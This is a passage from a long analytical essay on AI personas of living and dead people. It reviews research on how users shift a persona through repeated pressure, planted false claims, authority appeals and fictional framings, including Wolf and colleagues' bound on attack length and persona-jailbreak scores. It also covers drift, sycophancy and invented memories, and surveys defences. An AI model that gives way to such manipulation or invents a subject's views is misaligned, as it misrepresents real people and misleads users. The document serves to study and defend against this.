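Lind will also change some of her views, and a persona could in principle do the same. Brunet argues that it should, and that the best clone diverges from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself". He wants a clone to match the range of answers a person might give, which depends on the situation and on what has happened to the person before. He calls this standard "climate fidelity", comparing a person to the weather, which forecasters cannot predict far ahead even though they know the climate.

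This definition has considerable merit. A persona that kept repeating Lind's 2026 positions in 2032, after other cities had tried congestion charges, could badly misrepresent her. It would also be unfair to mark a clone down for every difference from what she says six months later, since she wouldn't repeat all her own answers either.

Checking is difficult because Lind has only one life, and nobody can observe the other ways her opinions might have developed. Brunet accepts this and says researchers can only estimate the range of possibilities from limited repetitions and a model whose assumptions they should report. He also knows of no study in which judges have talked to a clone for weeks or months to see when they can tell it from the real person.

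A deeper obstacle may be that people often change their views because of what happens to them. Lind might soften her position after losing votes over it, but her persona has no seat to lose. Brunet conjectures that a system whose operator can undo its mistakes will not develop the caution of someone who has to live with theirs.

A persona that may change its mind is also much harder to defend. Suppose a lobbyist argues with Lind's persona until it supports a congestion charge. He can claim that Lind would have changed her mind too if she had heard the same arguments, and nothing in her record can prove him wrong. If the operator has fixed the persona at her last confirmed position, anyone can compare its answer with a dated document and see that it has changed.

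Some services for the dead use an extreme form of freezing, in which the software only retrieves what the person recorded. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes one, HereAfter AI, whose customers record stories that relatives can later "converse" with. StoryFile does much the same with video. Such a system can still play the wrong clip or an outdated one, but it can't invent an opinion. It is also of little use for questions the recordings don't cover.

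For a persona that speaks publicly in a living person's name, freezing its views is the better rule, provided that she can update them and users can see their date. The persona will sometimes be out of date, but she can find and correct that. Predictions of how her views might change belong in research or behind a clear label, so that nobody mistakes them for her own statements.

### When nobody can ask the subject

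A dead subject can't confirm or update anything, so a persona can only be checked against the record and the memories of people who knew the person. Mourners do judge bots by their memories. One interviewee in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* expected to find a bot ridiculous if it differed greatly from the loved one they remembered. But talking to the persona may change those memories.

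Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of somebody dead for at least a month. Most of the dead were parents or grandparents. Most users had built the persona themselves on Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so they were its operators as well as its users.

People who made chatbots of their relatives chose carefully what to put in. One woman included her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. Another told the persona of her father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way", when its manner seemed wrong. She also said she was gradually forgetting his stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. When one man's simulated uncle forgot things, the man attributed it to his uncle's age.

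Nobody was attacking the persona, but each correction moved it towards what the user remembered or wished for. The persona became kinder than the real father, who is dead and cannot say that he was stricter.

Influence also ran from the persona to the user. The woman who had protected her family's reputation showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The persona replied that it had been windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. The woman could not remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the agent had invented it. She had no way to find out.

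In a November 2026 paper quoted at length in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), the philosopher Helena Ward describes the danger of *mnemonic distortion*, in which a system's false statements about a dead person become part of how the living remember them. Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable and that a sibling's version of events can also alter it. But she argues that these systems are distinctive because they present true and invented statements in the same voice and style, with nothing to mark the difference.

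She compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. The familiar passages are right, so you believe the unfamiliar ones, some of which are made up. Grief makes checking even harder. A mourner who wants only comfort can also be misled, because asking a simulated father about today's news leaves the mourner with a belief about what he would have thought.

The evidence that this happens is suggestive but thin. Li and Lan did not set out to measure accuracy, so they can't say how many participants acquired false memories. They also recruited online, which may have favoured people who like the technology. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American study that gives the mechanism some experimental support. A chatbot slipped small errors into conversations, and people formed more false memories and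 retained fewer correct ones. It is uncertain how far this applies to mourners' memories of people they knew for decades.

Ward says the risk depends on design. An operator could do more than Doubao did for the scarf by marking which statements come from the record and which the model generated, and by keeping the original letters and recordings where the family can consult them. Users may not want this, though. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that a bot feels real when it fits the mourner's emotions, even if it gets facts wrong.

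AI portrayals of the dead are sometimes used outside the family. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) mentions Stacey Wales, whose family created an AI-generated victim's statement for a court, depicting her late brother. When relatives disagree about what a dead person would have wanted, a court or a newspaper would normally ask several people who knew the person. If they have all spent months talking to the same persona, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the persona may have influenced them all.

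## How does a conversation move the persona away from its subject?

The model continues whatever text it is given, so a conversation can change how it portrays Mara Lind. If her persona's system prompt describes a councillor who opposes a congestion charge, the most likely continuation is an argument against the charge. After twenty messages in which she warms to the idea, an argument in favour may become more likely.

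A user's messages therefore act as evidence about who is speaking, even when the user is not trying to manipulate the model. The woman who told her simulated father that he never used to talk to her that way gave the model such evidence.

### Two voices in one model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put this idea into mathematical form. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone types anything, the bad source has a small weight, α, and the good source has the rest:

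P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Each piece of text the model reads then shifts the weights towards the source more likely to have produced it. Wolf and colleagues were describing rude or harmful behaviour, but their account also fits a persona. One source keeps to Lind's views, and the other might be a typical politician who likes congestion charges.

Suppose the odds are 19 to 1 that the persona's next answer will be faithful to the councillor's views. A resident then presses the persona to support the charge. Each of his messages is twice as likely to appear in a conversation where the councillor gives in as in one where she stands firm, so each message halves the odds.

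| Pressing messages | Odds for the faithful voice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 2.38 to 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.59 to 1 | 37% |

The first message lowers the probability by only 5 percentage points, while the fifth lowers it by 17. An operator who tested the persona by pushing twice would probably conclude it was fairly sound.

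Better starting odds help less than one might hope. If the persona began at 999 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, the unfaithful voice would be about fifty times rarer at the start, but the resident would need only twice as many messages, ten instead of five, to bring the odds below even.

Wolf and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. As long as the bad source has any weight at all, some text exists that will bring the model's average behaviour as close as one likes to the bad source's. The text needs at most this many sentences:

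(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

ε is how close the behaviour must come to the bad source's, on a scale from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. β is the least that an average sentence from the bad source adds to the evidence for that source. In Lind's case, counting each message as one sentence, α is 5% and β is log 2, or about 0.69. The formula then gives about ten messages to bring the behaviour within 0.1 of the unfaithful voice's. Because α is inside a logarithm, making that voice rarer only slowly increases the length of text needed.

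The theorem assumes that the model divides into two such sources, that nobody retrains it during the conversation, and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. It also assumes that the bad source behaves badly on average after any prompt. That assumption fits insults better than some misrepresentations. For example, a source that leaves out Lind's conditions on housing might well include them when a resident asks.

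A resident can't learn how to write such a text from a proof that it exists, and a filter outside the model could still block the answer. But Wolf and colleagues produced such texts for Llama 2 13B chat by training a copy of it to behave badly and taking sentences from the copy. About three sentences were enough to make the original behave badly too, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one more sentence. The copy only approximates a "bad source", because nobody can extract a model's real components, if it has them.

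They also prove that a longer protective prompt forces an attack to be longer but cannot rule it out. This applies to a persona's system prompt too. In a conversation, however, the model's own replies also count as evidence. If Lind's persona refused four times, and each refusal raised the odds by half, the faithful voice would still have a 75% chance of giving the fifth answer, instead of the 37% it would have if the refusals had no effect. Presumably, a persona that has conceded one point will also concede the next more easily.

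Suppliers train current models to give an operator's instructions more weight than a user's, so the models won't follow this arithmetic exactly. The mixture account is good for predicting which way a conversation will push a persona, but poor for predicting how many messages that will take.

### Asking again

A user who doesn't want to argue can repeat the question in separate conversations until the persona gives an unfaithful answer. If the odds of a faithful answer are 19 to 1, asking 14 times gives a slightly better than even chance of at least one unfaithful answer, which is all the user needs for a screenshot.

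How much a persona's answers vary when the same questions are repeated depends heavily on the model. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play 100 personas. Each persona answered 30 moral questions ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Answers from the most stable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, typically varied by about 0.01 points between repetitions, and those from the least stable by about 0.3, a 33-fold difference. Model family explained nearly all of the difference in stability between models.

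The models differed much less in how far their answers changed from one persona to another, with only a 1.6-fold difference between the highest and lowest. An operator's choice of supplier may therefore matter more for getting the same answer twice than for getting a distinctive one. But a stable persona can be consistently wrong, and the researchers did not press these personas to change their minds. They also kept the models' randomness low, and stability fell quickly when they raised it for several OpenAI models.

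### False evidence about the subject

A resident might mention in passing that Lind decided to support the congestion charge at a meeting last month. If the search finds no report of the meeting, the model has only the resident's claim to go on. The easiest way for the model to continue the conversation is to accept the claim and explain why Lind changed position.

*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a concentrated form of false evidence. The researchers gave each of eight models a personality through the system prompt, and assumed the attacker could not edit that prompt. The attacker sent a list of personality questions with answers already filled in, all describing the opposite personality. The list contained no instruction to change. The researchers then gave the model a different personality test.

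They measured the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is scored from 1 to 5, so it can move by at most four points. The shift score is the average distance the targeted traits moved in the attacker's direction, as a percentage of those four points. If the attacker tries to lower a persona's agreeableness and it falls from 5 to 2, that trait scores 75. Movement in the opposite direction counts as zero.

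On one 44-question test, the attack scored 89.94 for GPT-4o and 95.58 for DeepSeek-V3, which is close to a complete reversal. Filling the conversation with unrelated text scored 0 and 1.18, so length alone had almost no effect. In a smaller experiment, keeping the relevant questions but randomising the answers reduced scores to between 10 and 40. This supports the idea that the model responds to what the text implies about the speaker.

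The attack scored lowest, at 44.97, on ChatHaruhi, a role-playing model. Sandhan and colleagues think its training on fixed characters and its use of retrieved text probably protected it. They also found that shifting one trait shifted the others, and that the traits were more tightly linked than in people. An attacker may therefore change more of a persona than intended.

The researchers tried three guardrails:

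- Warning the model about manipulation worked best, but failed once the attack was long enough.
- Adding examples of the correct personality slowed the shift without preventing it.
- Rewording the user's messages gave inconsistent results, because the new wording sometimes preserved the attack.

These results concern personality traits, and a persona of Lind could become much less agreeable and still oppose the congestion charge. None of the personas represented a real person, and the models, which also included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The attack should also work especially well on a personality test, because the test closely resembles the attacker's list of questions and answers. In scenarios closer to real use, such as tutoring and customer support, the attack's success rate reached only about 30%, even on the more vulnerable models.

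### Authority, friendship and politeness

People also change one another's answers through social pressure. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSIST, a test built around six kinds of pressure: authority, conformity, emotional appeals, urgency, returning a favour and personal relationships. A user might claim to be Lind's party leader, or an old friend she can speak freely to.

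PERSIST measures whether an assistant remembers its own user's preferences under such pressure. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a system treats every message as a reason to update, repeated weak hints will gradually weaken a well-founded belief, much as with the halving odds. They warn that a system that never updates will also fail, because users do change their preferences. A persona fixed at its subject's last confirmed positions has less need to update.

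The evidence on political opinions is more direct. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 American policy dilemmas. Each time, the model learned the user's political identity, the user's opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

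Llama 3.3 70B's replies differed by about ten points depending on whether the user had expressed a left-wing or a right-wing opinion, while Qwen3-32B's differed by only one. Kimi K2.5 moved away from users' stated opinions, so its replies differed by about five points in the opposite direction. However, it moved strongly towards the opinions it inferred from users' identity. The models most sensitive to identity tended to be less sensitive to stated opinions, so an operator who tests a persona only by arguing with it could miss a more serious weakness, its sensitivity to the user's identity.

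Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a political persona. The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the positions the models took, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users moved them. An operator who relies on a system prompt may therefore get a persona that starts with Lind's position on the congestion charge, but that residents can move about as far as they could move the model without a persona.

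The personas were broad types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", not models of individuals with a record to consult. Each test lasted one message, and Fu and colleagues think longer conversations could produce larger shifts. The model judges' scores matched human ratings only moderately on a sample of replies.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The Lind persona might move slightly toward the views of a shopkeeper who mentions his politics, and move differently for a cyclist. Neither resident would be likely to notice, because replies to users who had only stated their identity looked more balanced than replies to users who had argued for a position.

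A persona may be easier to persuade if it has positions but no reasons for them. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) compared invented personas that had full backgrounds with versions that had only a basic identity and an initial view. Their descriptions supported 85% of what the full personas said about themselves, compared with 63% for the thin versions. The full personas also drew on about four personal reasons when weighing an argument, compared with two for the thin versions.

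Persuaders succeeded less often against these detailed personas than against those in three earlier benchmarks. With one model and a simple method, the success rate was 20%, compared with 78% or more on the earlier benchmarks. But Zhuang and colleagues counted a success only if the persona accepted the point unconditionally, so the detailed backgrounds may explain only part of the difference. Their persuaders also tried to lead personas to a factual conclusion that the evidence supported. Lind's persona would diverge from her even if it gave way to a good argument, because she hasn't heard that argument.

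Telling the persona to argue back may not help. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with groups of AI agents, in which instructions that encouraged debate made their personas less stable.

### Hypothetical and fictional frames

A user can also ask what Lind would say if she had changed her mind, or ask for a scene in which she has. The persona can answer without claiming that she has changed her mind. But the conversation then contains an example of Lind arguing for the charge, and a later reply may present that argument as her actual view. Someone can also take a screenshot that leaves out the hypothetical as soon as the persona answers. Vanniall's experience with Muse shows that the label "fictional" can also lead the model to drop an objection it has just raised.

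Sandhan and colleagues tried two attacks that used a fictional frame. One put the request in a story within a story, and scored 47 for GPT-4o and 67 for DeepSeek-V3. The other cast the model as a character who rejected its original persona. It failed completely on GPT-4o, with a score of 0, and succeeded almost completely on DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 92.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity during conversations to find which messages move it away from the helpful assistant character it was trained to have. The model moved away from this character when users asked it to take on a voice in creative writing, confided in it emotionally, or asked about its own nature. It stayed in character when they made practical requests or asked for technical explanations.

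A persona of Lind already speaks differently from the default assistant, so these results don't show whether such messages would make it less like her. They do suggest that subject matter has its own effect. A grieving relative or a lonely fan may shift a persona without trying to, while a resident asking about bin collections probably won't.

### Drift in long conversations

Personas can also lose their character when nobody pushes them. An early demonstration is *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other under different instructions. One might have to reply in French, for example, and the other to be joyful. Within eight rounds, the copy being tested followed its own instruction much less and had begun to follow the other copy's, which it had never seen.

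The researchers suspected that the persona drifts because of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model gives different weights to earlier parts of the text. In a smaller model of the same family, the weight on the system prompt dropped each time the agent began a new turn. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, because the drop and the drift occurring together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

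Those chatbots, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The students chatted with a friend about their school day, while four AI judges rated their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In 200 conversations where the researchers did nothing to prevent drift, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages.

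The students lost most of their symptoms even though the friend was neutral and did not argue with them. Leins and colleagues left out milder personas because earlier work had found almost no drift in them. This suggests that unusual traits fade first, perhaps because the model falls back on more typical behaviour. Lind's persona could similarly lose her bluntness and the objections that set her apart from other councillors. But the study measured symptoms, and a documented opinion may last longer if retrieval supplies it again with each question.

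Drift does not always build up gradually. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the default assistant character during long programming sessions. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. In their main session, 17 of 23 models moved by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, typically by stating preferences they would otherwise deny having.

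Across 57 sessions, the shift appeared within the first tenth of the session and then shrank slightly. Sections of unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the kind of text seemed to matter more than the history of the particular session. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted most (1.20 points), GPT-6 barely shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

The size of the shift depends on which AI model judges it, and in the larger set, scores from one pair of judges showed no overall effect. But measures that used no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, also changed in the main session. An operator therefore can't assume a persona is safe for its first ten messages, or that every current model has the same problem.

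### Lost instructions

Sometimes the model stops receiving its persona altogether. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automated status checks, Paul greeted its user by talking about "Paul" as somebody else.

Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive checks had made the model gradually lose the persona. He replayed them with the persona's instructions in place and saw no failures in 46 attempts. The failures turned out to happen because the surrounding software sent the instructions when a session began but not when it resumed, although the model still received the whole earlier conversation.

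When he reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 when he supplied the instructions on every turn. The preceding conversation also made a difference. All ten sessions failed after a single automated check without the instructions, but none of 20 lost the persona after a human conversation rich in Paul's character. Restoring the instructions brought the persona back in all ten sessions where he tried it.

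The loss was not always visible. In one variation, the user didn't address the agent by name, and none of ten agents showed obvious confusion, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked whom the user was talking to. In another test, 18 agents seemed to recover after the user corrected them, but only one of them still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions.

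This happened with one persona on one model. OpenClaw, the software involved, now resends the instructions by default, but older versions still have the fault. If it affected Lind's persona, residents could continue a pleasant conversation about planning after her positions and limits had disappeared from the model's instructions. The model might still call itself Lind, because her name appears throughout the conversation, but answer new questions as a general-purpose assistant would.

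## Can the model be made to hold to the subject's views?

If residents can talk Mara Lind's persona into supporting a congestion charge, the obvious remedy is to make the model put her office's instructions ahead of theirs. Suppliers already train models to do this, and operators can strengthen the effect by repeating the persona's instructions. Neither method gives the model new information about Lind's views, and users can often get round both. Other defences retrain the model, control which claims can change its stored beliefs, or adjust its internal activity while it writes.

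### Ranking instructions

Researchers call a ranking like OpenAI's Chain of Command an *instruction hierarchy*. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of such rankings, separates following a hierarchy from ordinary instruction following, because a hierarchy only matters when two instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the operator's system prompt, the user's saved settings, the user's messages, and data and tool outputs. Given two instructions, the model should follow both if they are compatible and the higher one if they conflict. Five levels make ten pairs in which conflicts can arise, and the model has to handle all ten correctly.

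*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to keep to its system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user requests in the training set to conflict with the system prompt, and the model being trained had to reason about the conflict to earn its reward. The model was also meant to help with any part of the request that did not conflict. If a resident asks for Lind's bus policy and also orders the persona to back the congestion charge, a well-trained model should answer the first part and decline the second.

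Models do not always manage this. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give so much weight to the user's request that it overrides the system prompt. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested three invented service personas under a mixture of pressures. Their consistency scores, all above 0.80 under light pressure, fell to 0.61 for a healthcare assistant, 0.64 for a financial adviser and 0.67 for a customer support agent. When a user claimed authority, the financial adviser implied that returns were guaranteed, which its instructions explicitly forbade. Lind's ban on making commitments in her name is the same kind of rule.

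Even a perfect ranking would leave a large gap, because it only settles conflicts between instructions. False evidence about Lind, such as a claim that she came round to supporting the charge last month, contains no instruction, so the ranking does not apply to it. An operator can narrow the gap by stating in the system prompt that users' claims about Lind are not evidence of her views, because accepting such a claim would then break a higher-ranked instruction.

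The ranking also puts Lind's own speeches below the messages of the person arguing with her persona, because the speeches usually reach the model through retrieval and so count as data, the lowest rank. Ranking data last is sensible for web pages that may contain hidden commands, but it works poorly for the record the persona should be faithful to. Her office would do better to put her firmest positions, with their conditions, in the system prompt and leave the rest to retrieval.

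### Repeating the instructions

Personas drift as a conversation grows, so an operator can resend the instructions. The study by Leins and colleagues, in which simulated students' ADHD symptoms faded, mainly compared ways to do this. It covered 1,200 conversations, 200 for each method.

The short reminder was two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona. The full reminder repeated the whole description. For the targeted reminder, a second model read the persona, the last four messages, and a table showing which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. It then wrote two to four sentences of advice for the next reply.

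The researchers also varied when reminders were sent. In some conversations, reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, software sent one whenever the symptom rating had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value.

| Reminder | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
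| Short | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

No method stopped the drift completely. The last column covers only the period after message 8, when reminders could begin to work. That is why the targeted method could cut the rate of drift by 87% and still end almost eight points below where it started.

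Sending reminders only after drift was detected gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, probably because the persona had already drifted by the time the software could act. It also took more reminders, typically five per conversation if they were short or four if they were full, compared with three on the fixed schedule. An operator without a monitoring system could therefore reasonably start by resending the full description at regular intervals. Each reminder applied only to the next reply, and the ratings soon fell again between reminders.

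The targeted method looks the most promising for a persona like Lind's. A monitor could detect that the persona has stopped mentioning the railway station and prompt it to restore that condition. But the 87% may overstate how well the method works, because the same symptom questionnaire guided the corrections and measured the result. The tested monitor also took its targets from the student's first few replies, not from the written description, so it would have preserved any errors in those replies. A monitor for Lind's persona would need to use her confirmed positions as its target.

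Some of a reminder's effect may be unrelated to the persona. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens (words or word fragments) into long programming sessions. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed an example of the required format. On four new formatting tasks, compliance rose by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no persona worked just as well. An operator who tests a persona reminder should also test a version without the persona.

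Leins and colleagues inserted their reminders in the user's turn, labelled as coming from the system. That was harmless in a simulation, but a resident talking to a public persona could type the same label. The persona should therefore receive its reminders through a channel that users cannot write to.

A related fix helps the model keep track of who said what. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) studied conversations between two AI agents, one of which played a client seeking help. Before each reply, the software relabelled the whole history from the point of view of the agent about to speak, marking every line as its own or its partner's. With an ordinary history, human annotators found that an agent had adopted its partner's role or outlook in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the models. With the relabelled history, they found no such cases.

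The client's answers about its concerns and emotions also drifted less, though only modestly. Nobody in these conversations was trying to manipulate anyone. Relabelling can keep Lind's persona from mistaking a resident's opinion for Lind's own, but the resident could still persuade it.

### Training the persona to say it doesn't know

Instructions to hold to a person's views are easy to add but apparently easy to undermine. *Open Character Training* (2025) compared ways of giving an assistant a character and found that personas set only in the system prompt were "particularly brittle". Adversarial instructions often made the model drop the character and answer like a generic helpful assistant. Developers have therefore tried to train the persona into the model.

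In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained separate models to play Beethoven, Cleopatra, Martin Luther King and six other historical or fictional figures. They gave GPT-3.5 each figure's biography and had it write 1,400 to 2,200 scenes from that person's life, including dialogue and private thoughts. They then trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model, on each figure's scenes.

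Shao and colleagues added fewer than 100 *protective scenes* for each figure, in which someone keeps asking about things the character could not know and the character responds with confusion. Without these scenes, the model trained as Beethoven answered a request for a Python sorting program, but with them it said it didn't understand and asked for an explanation. They report that the training carried over to new questions, but they give selected examples rather than a measured rate.

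For a living subject, this approach has two drawbacks. The scenes contain details that a language model made up, which is tolerable for Cleopatra, but Lind's persona would be trained on invented conversations. By GPT-3.5's ratings, the trained models also were weak at reflecting their characters' values, though they did well on personality and memory. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models' shorter answers lowered the values score. Values matter most in a councillor's persona, so the weakness would be serious if it is real.

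Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RoleBreak*, found that protective training can be very narrow. A Beethoven character with this training refused the Python question in English but wrote the program when they asked in Chinese. He also confidently explained plate tectonics. They call this *query sparsity*. The training examples cover only a tiny part of what users can ask, so a refusal learned in one subject or language may not extend to another.

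Their second cause, *role-query conflict*, arises when a question doesn't fit the role and the model tries to satisfy both. For example, a model playing Beethoven praised electronic music's innovative sounds when asked about the genre and its influence on classical compositions. A resident creates a similar conflict by asking Lind's persona why she changed her mind about the congestion charge.

To measure the problem, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,013 questions for 50 anonymised roles. Some questions were outside the character's field, in Chinese, or about gaps in the biography. Others clashed with a role description that the researchers had altered to resemble a similar person's. AI judges scored the answers. The *hallucination rate* in the table is the share of answers that did not fit the character's identity or knowledge.

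| Defence added to Llama 3 8B | Hallucination rate | Fit between answer and question (0–1) | Story coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.77 | 3.45 |
| Protective scenes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 3.19 |
| DITTO | 0.44 | 0.73 | 3.22 |
| RoleFact | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.14 |
| Narrator mode | 0.41 | 0.79 | 3.78 |

DITTO trains a model on examples in which a character receives questions meant for a different character. RoleFact weighs the model's own knowledge against retrieved facts. Even with the best of these defences, two answers in five were out of character. The questions were designed to cause failures and the model is now old, so current personas should fail less often. But query sparsity will probably remain a problem for any defence that relies on examples, since residents will always ask questions the examples don't cover.

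### What refusing costs

In the RoleBreak test, all three refusal-based defences made the answers fit the questions less well and the stories less coherent. Tang and colleagues designed *narrator mode* to avoid this. The model first expands the role into an outline of the character's background and behaviour. For each question, it then writes a short scene that gives the character a reason to respond. Finally, it checks the reply against the outline and the scene, and tries again if the reply doesn't match.

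On GPT-3.5, this lowered the hallucination rate from 0.48 to 0.36, and the answers fitted the questions better. But narrator mode works by inventing things. One question asked the first Ming emperor, who died in 1398, about his goals as chairman of the Organisation of African Unity. The model, playing the emperor, pointed out that the organisation came long after his reign, then imagined what its chairman would strive for.

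Nobody is likely to mistake this for the emperor's policy. But suppose Lind's persona said that it had no record of her view on school closures, then added that she would surely fight for the schools because she had once fought for the libraries. A resident might well take that as a promise.

Tang and colleagues designed for entertainment, where users often want the story to continue. They describe a user who asks a Beethoven persona about his recent symphony with Mozart, and count his flat denial as a failure because it blocks the user's fan fiction. For a persona that speaks for a real person, the denial is the right answer. The final check is the one step of the three worth keeping, and performance fell on all four measures when they removed it.

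A test written for fictional characters can also penalise honesty. *Deep Persona* (2026) proposes a stress test in which the examiner invents a shared memory, such as having had a beer with the character yesterday. The persona passes if it denies the memory and fails if it confirms it or says that it is an AI. But Lind is a real person who may have had that beer with the resident, and her persona has no way of knowing. The accurate reply, that it is an AI model with no record of the meeting, would fail the test.

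*Deep Persona* also fails any persona that gives a stock refusal such as "I can't do that". This rule is reasonable, because a bare refusal is of little use to a resident. Lind's persona can at least report her votes on related questions and offer to pass the question to her office.

Training can also reward consistency directly. In one method, a second model judges whether each line a persona speaks contradicts the persona's background, and these judgments serve as rewards. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this method reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

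The judge sees each line without the surrounding conversation. That should make it hard for a user's arguments to sway the judge, but it also hides some contradictions. For example, if the model is asked about a congestion charge and answers "Yes, I would support that", the judge cannot tell that the answer contradicts Lind's background, because it does not see the question.

### Training for the same answer under pressure

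*Consistency training* aims to make a model ignore pressure in the prompt. A developer asks the model the same question twice, once plainly and once with an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about what the user hopes to hear. The developer then trains the model to respond to the second version as it did to the first.

Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of the training matched the model's written answers, and the other matched its internal activity. Both reduced *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user, by about the same amount. Matching the answers worked better against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The training used the model's own plain answers as targets, so the developer didn't need a fixed collection of ideal answers, which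 can go out of date.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaks the same way. It pairs 100 harmful requests with disguised versions, such as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. A teacher copy of the model is given the direct request and refuses it, and the student learns to refuse the disguised version too.

For Lind's persona, a pair might consist of a plain question about the congestion charge and the same question from someone who claims to lead her party. This would address a weakness that system prompts seem not to fix, since giving a model a political persona hardly changed how far users could shift its views. The experiments used general assistants, though, so the method would still need testing on a persona of a real person.

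The method also makes the model keep its first answer, right or wrong. If the persona guesses when asked a plain question about school closures, consistency training will train it to defend the guess. Lind's office would need to replace the model's own answers with her confirmed positions, or with a statement that she has none.

Some cues should change the persona's answer. If a resident mentions that the proposed flats are five miles from the nearest station, that fact is relevant, and a persona trained to ignore it would misrepresent the subject's housing policy. Consistency training can also make a model more sycophantic. *Position* (2026), which argues for consistency as a training goal, cites an experiment in which this happened in models that researchers had built to study sycophancy.

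An operator who can train the model should probably train it to keep to the subject's record, and leave the opinions in the record. If Lind changes her mind about building heights, her office can edit a document the same afternoon, whereas changing a view trained into the model's parameters may take another round of training. Many operators can't train the model at all, because they rent one whose parameters only the supplier can change.

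### Deciding which claims to believe

A system can also store beliefs separately from the conversation and decide for each user message whether to let it change them. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the PERSIST pressure test, built CORE, which works this way. CORE tracks an assistant's beliefs about its user's preferences. They did not test whether it could protect a persona's beliefs about its subject.

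For each topic, CORE keeps a probability for every possible answer, including "unknown". When a message arrives, CORE estimates how relevant the message is to the topic, how ambiguous it is and how strongly it conflicts with the current belief. CORE then chooses one of three actions. *Commit* allows the belief to change. *Defer* leaves the belief unchanged when the evidence is relevant but unresolved, and *ignore* does the same when the message is irrelevant or describes something temporary. The assistant can also ask the user to clarify.

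After a commit, CORE sets a *gate*, g, between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the evidence to accept. The gate depends on the same three estimates and on how confident the earlier belief was. After a defer or an ignore, g is 0. The update rule is:

new belief in v ∝ old belief in v × exp(g × Δ(v))

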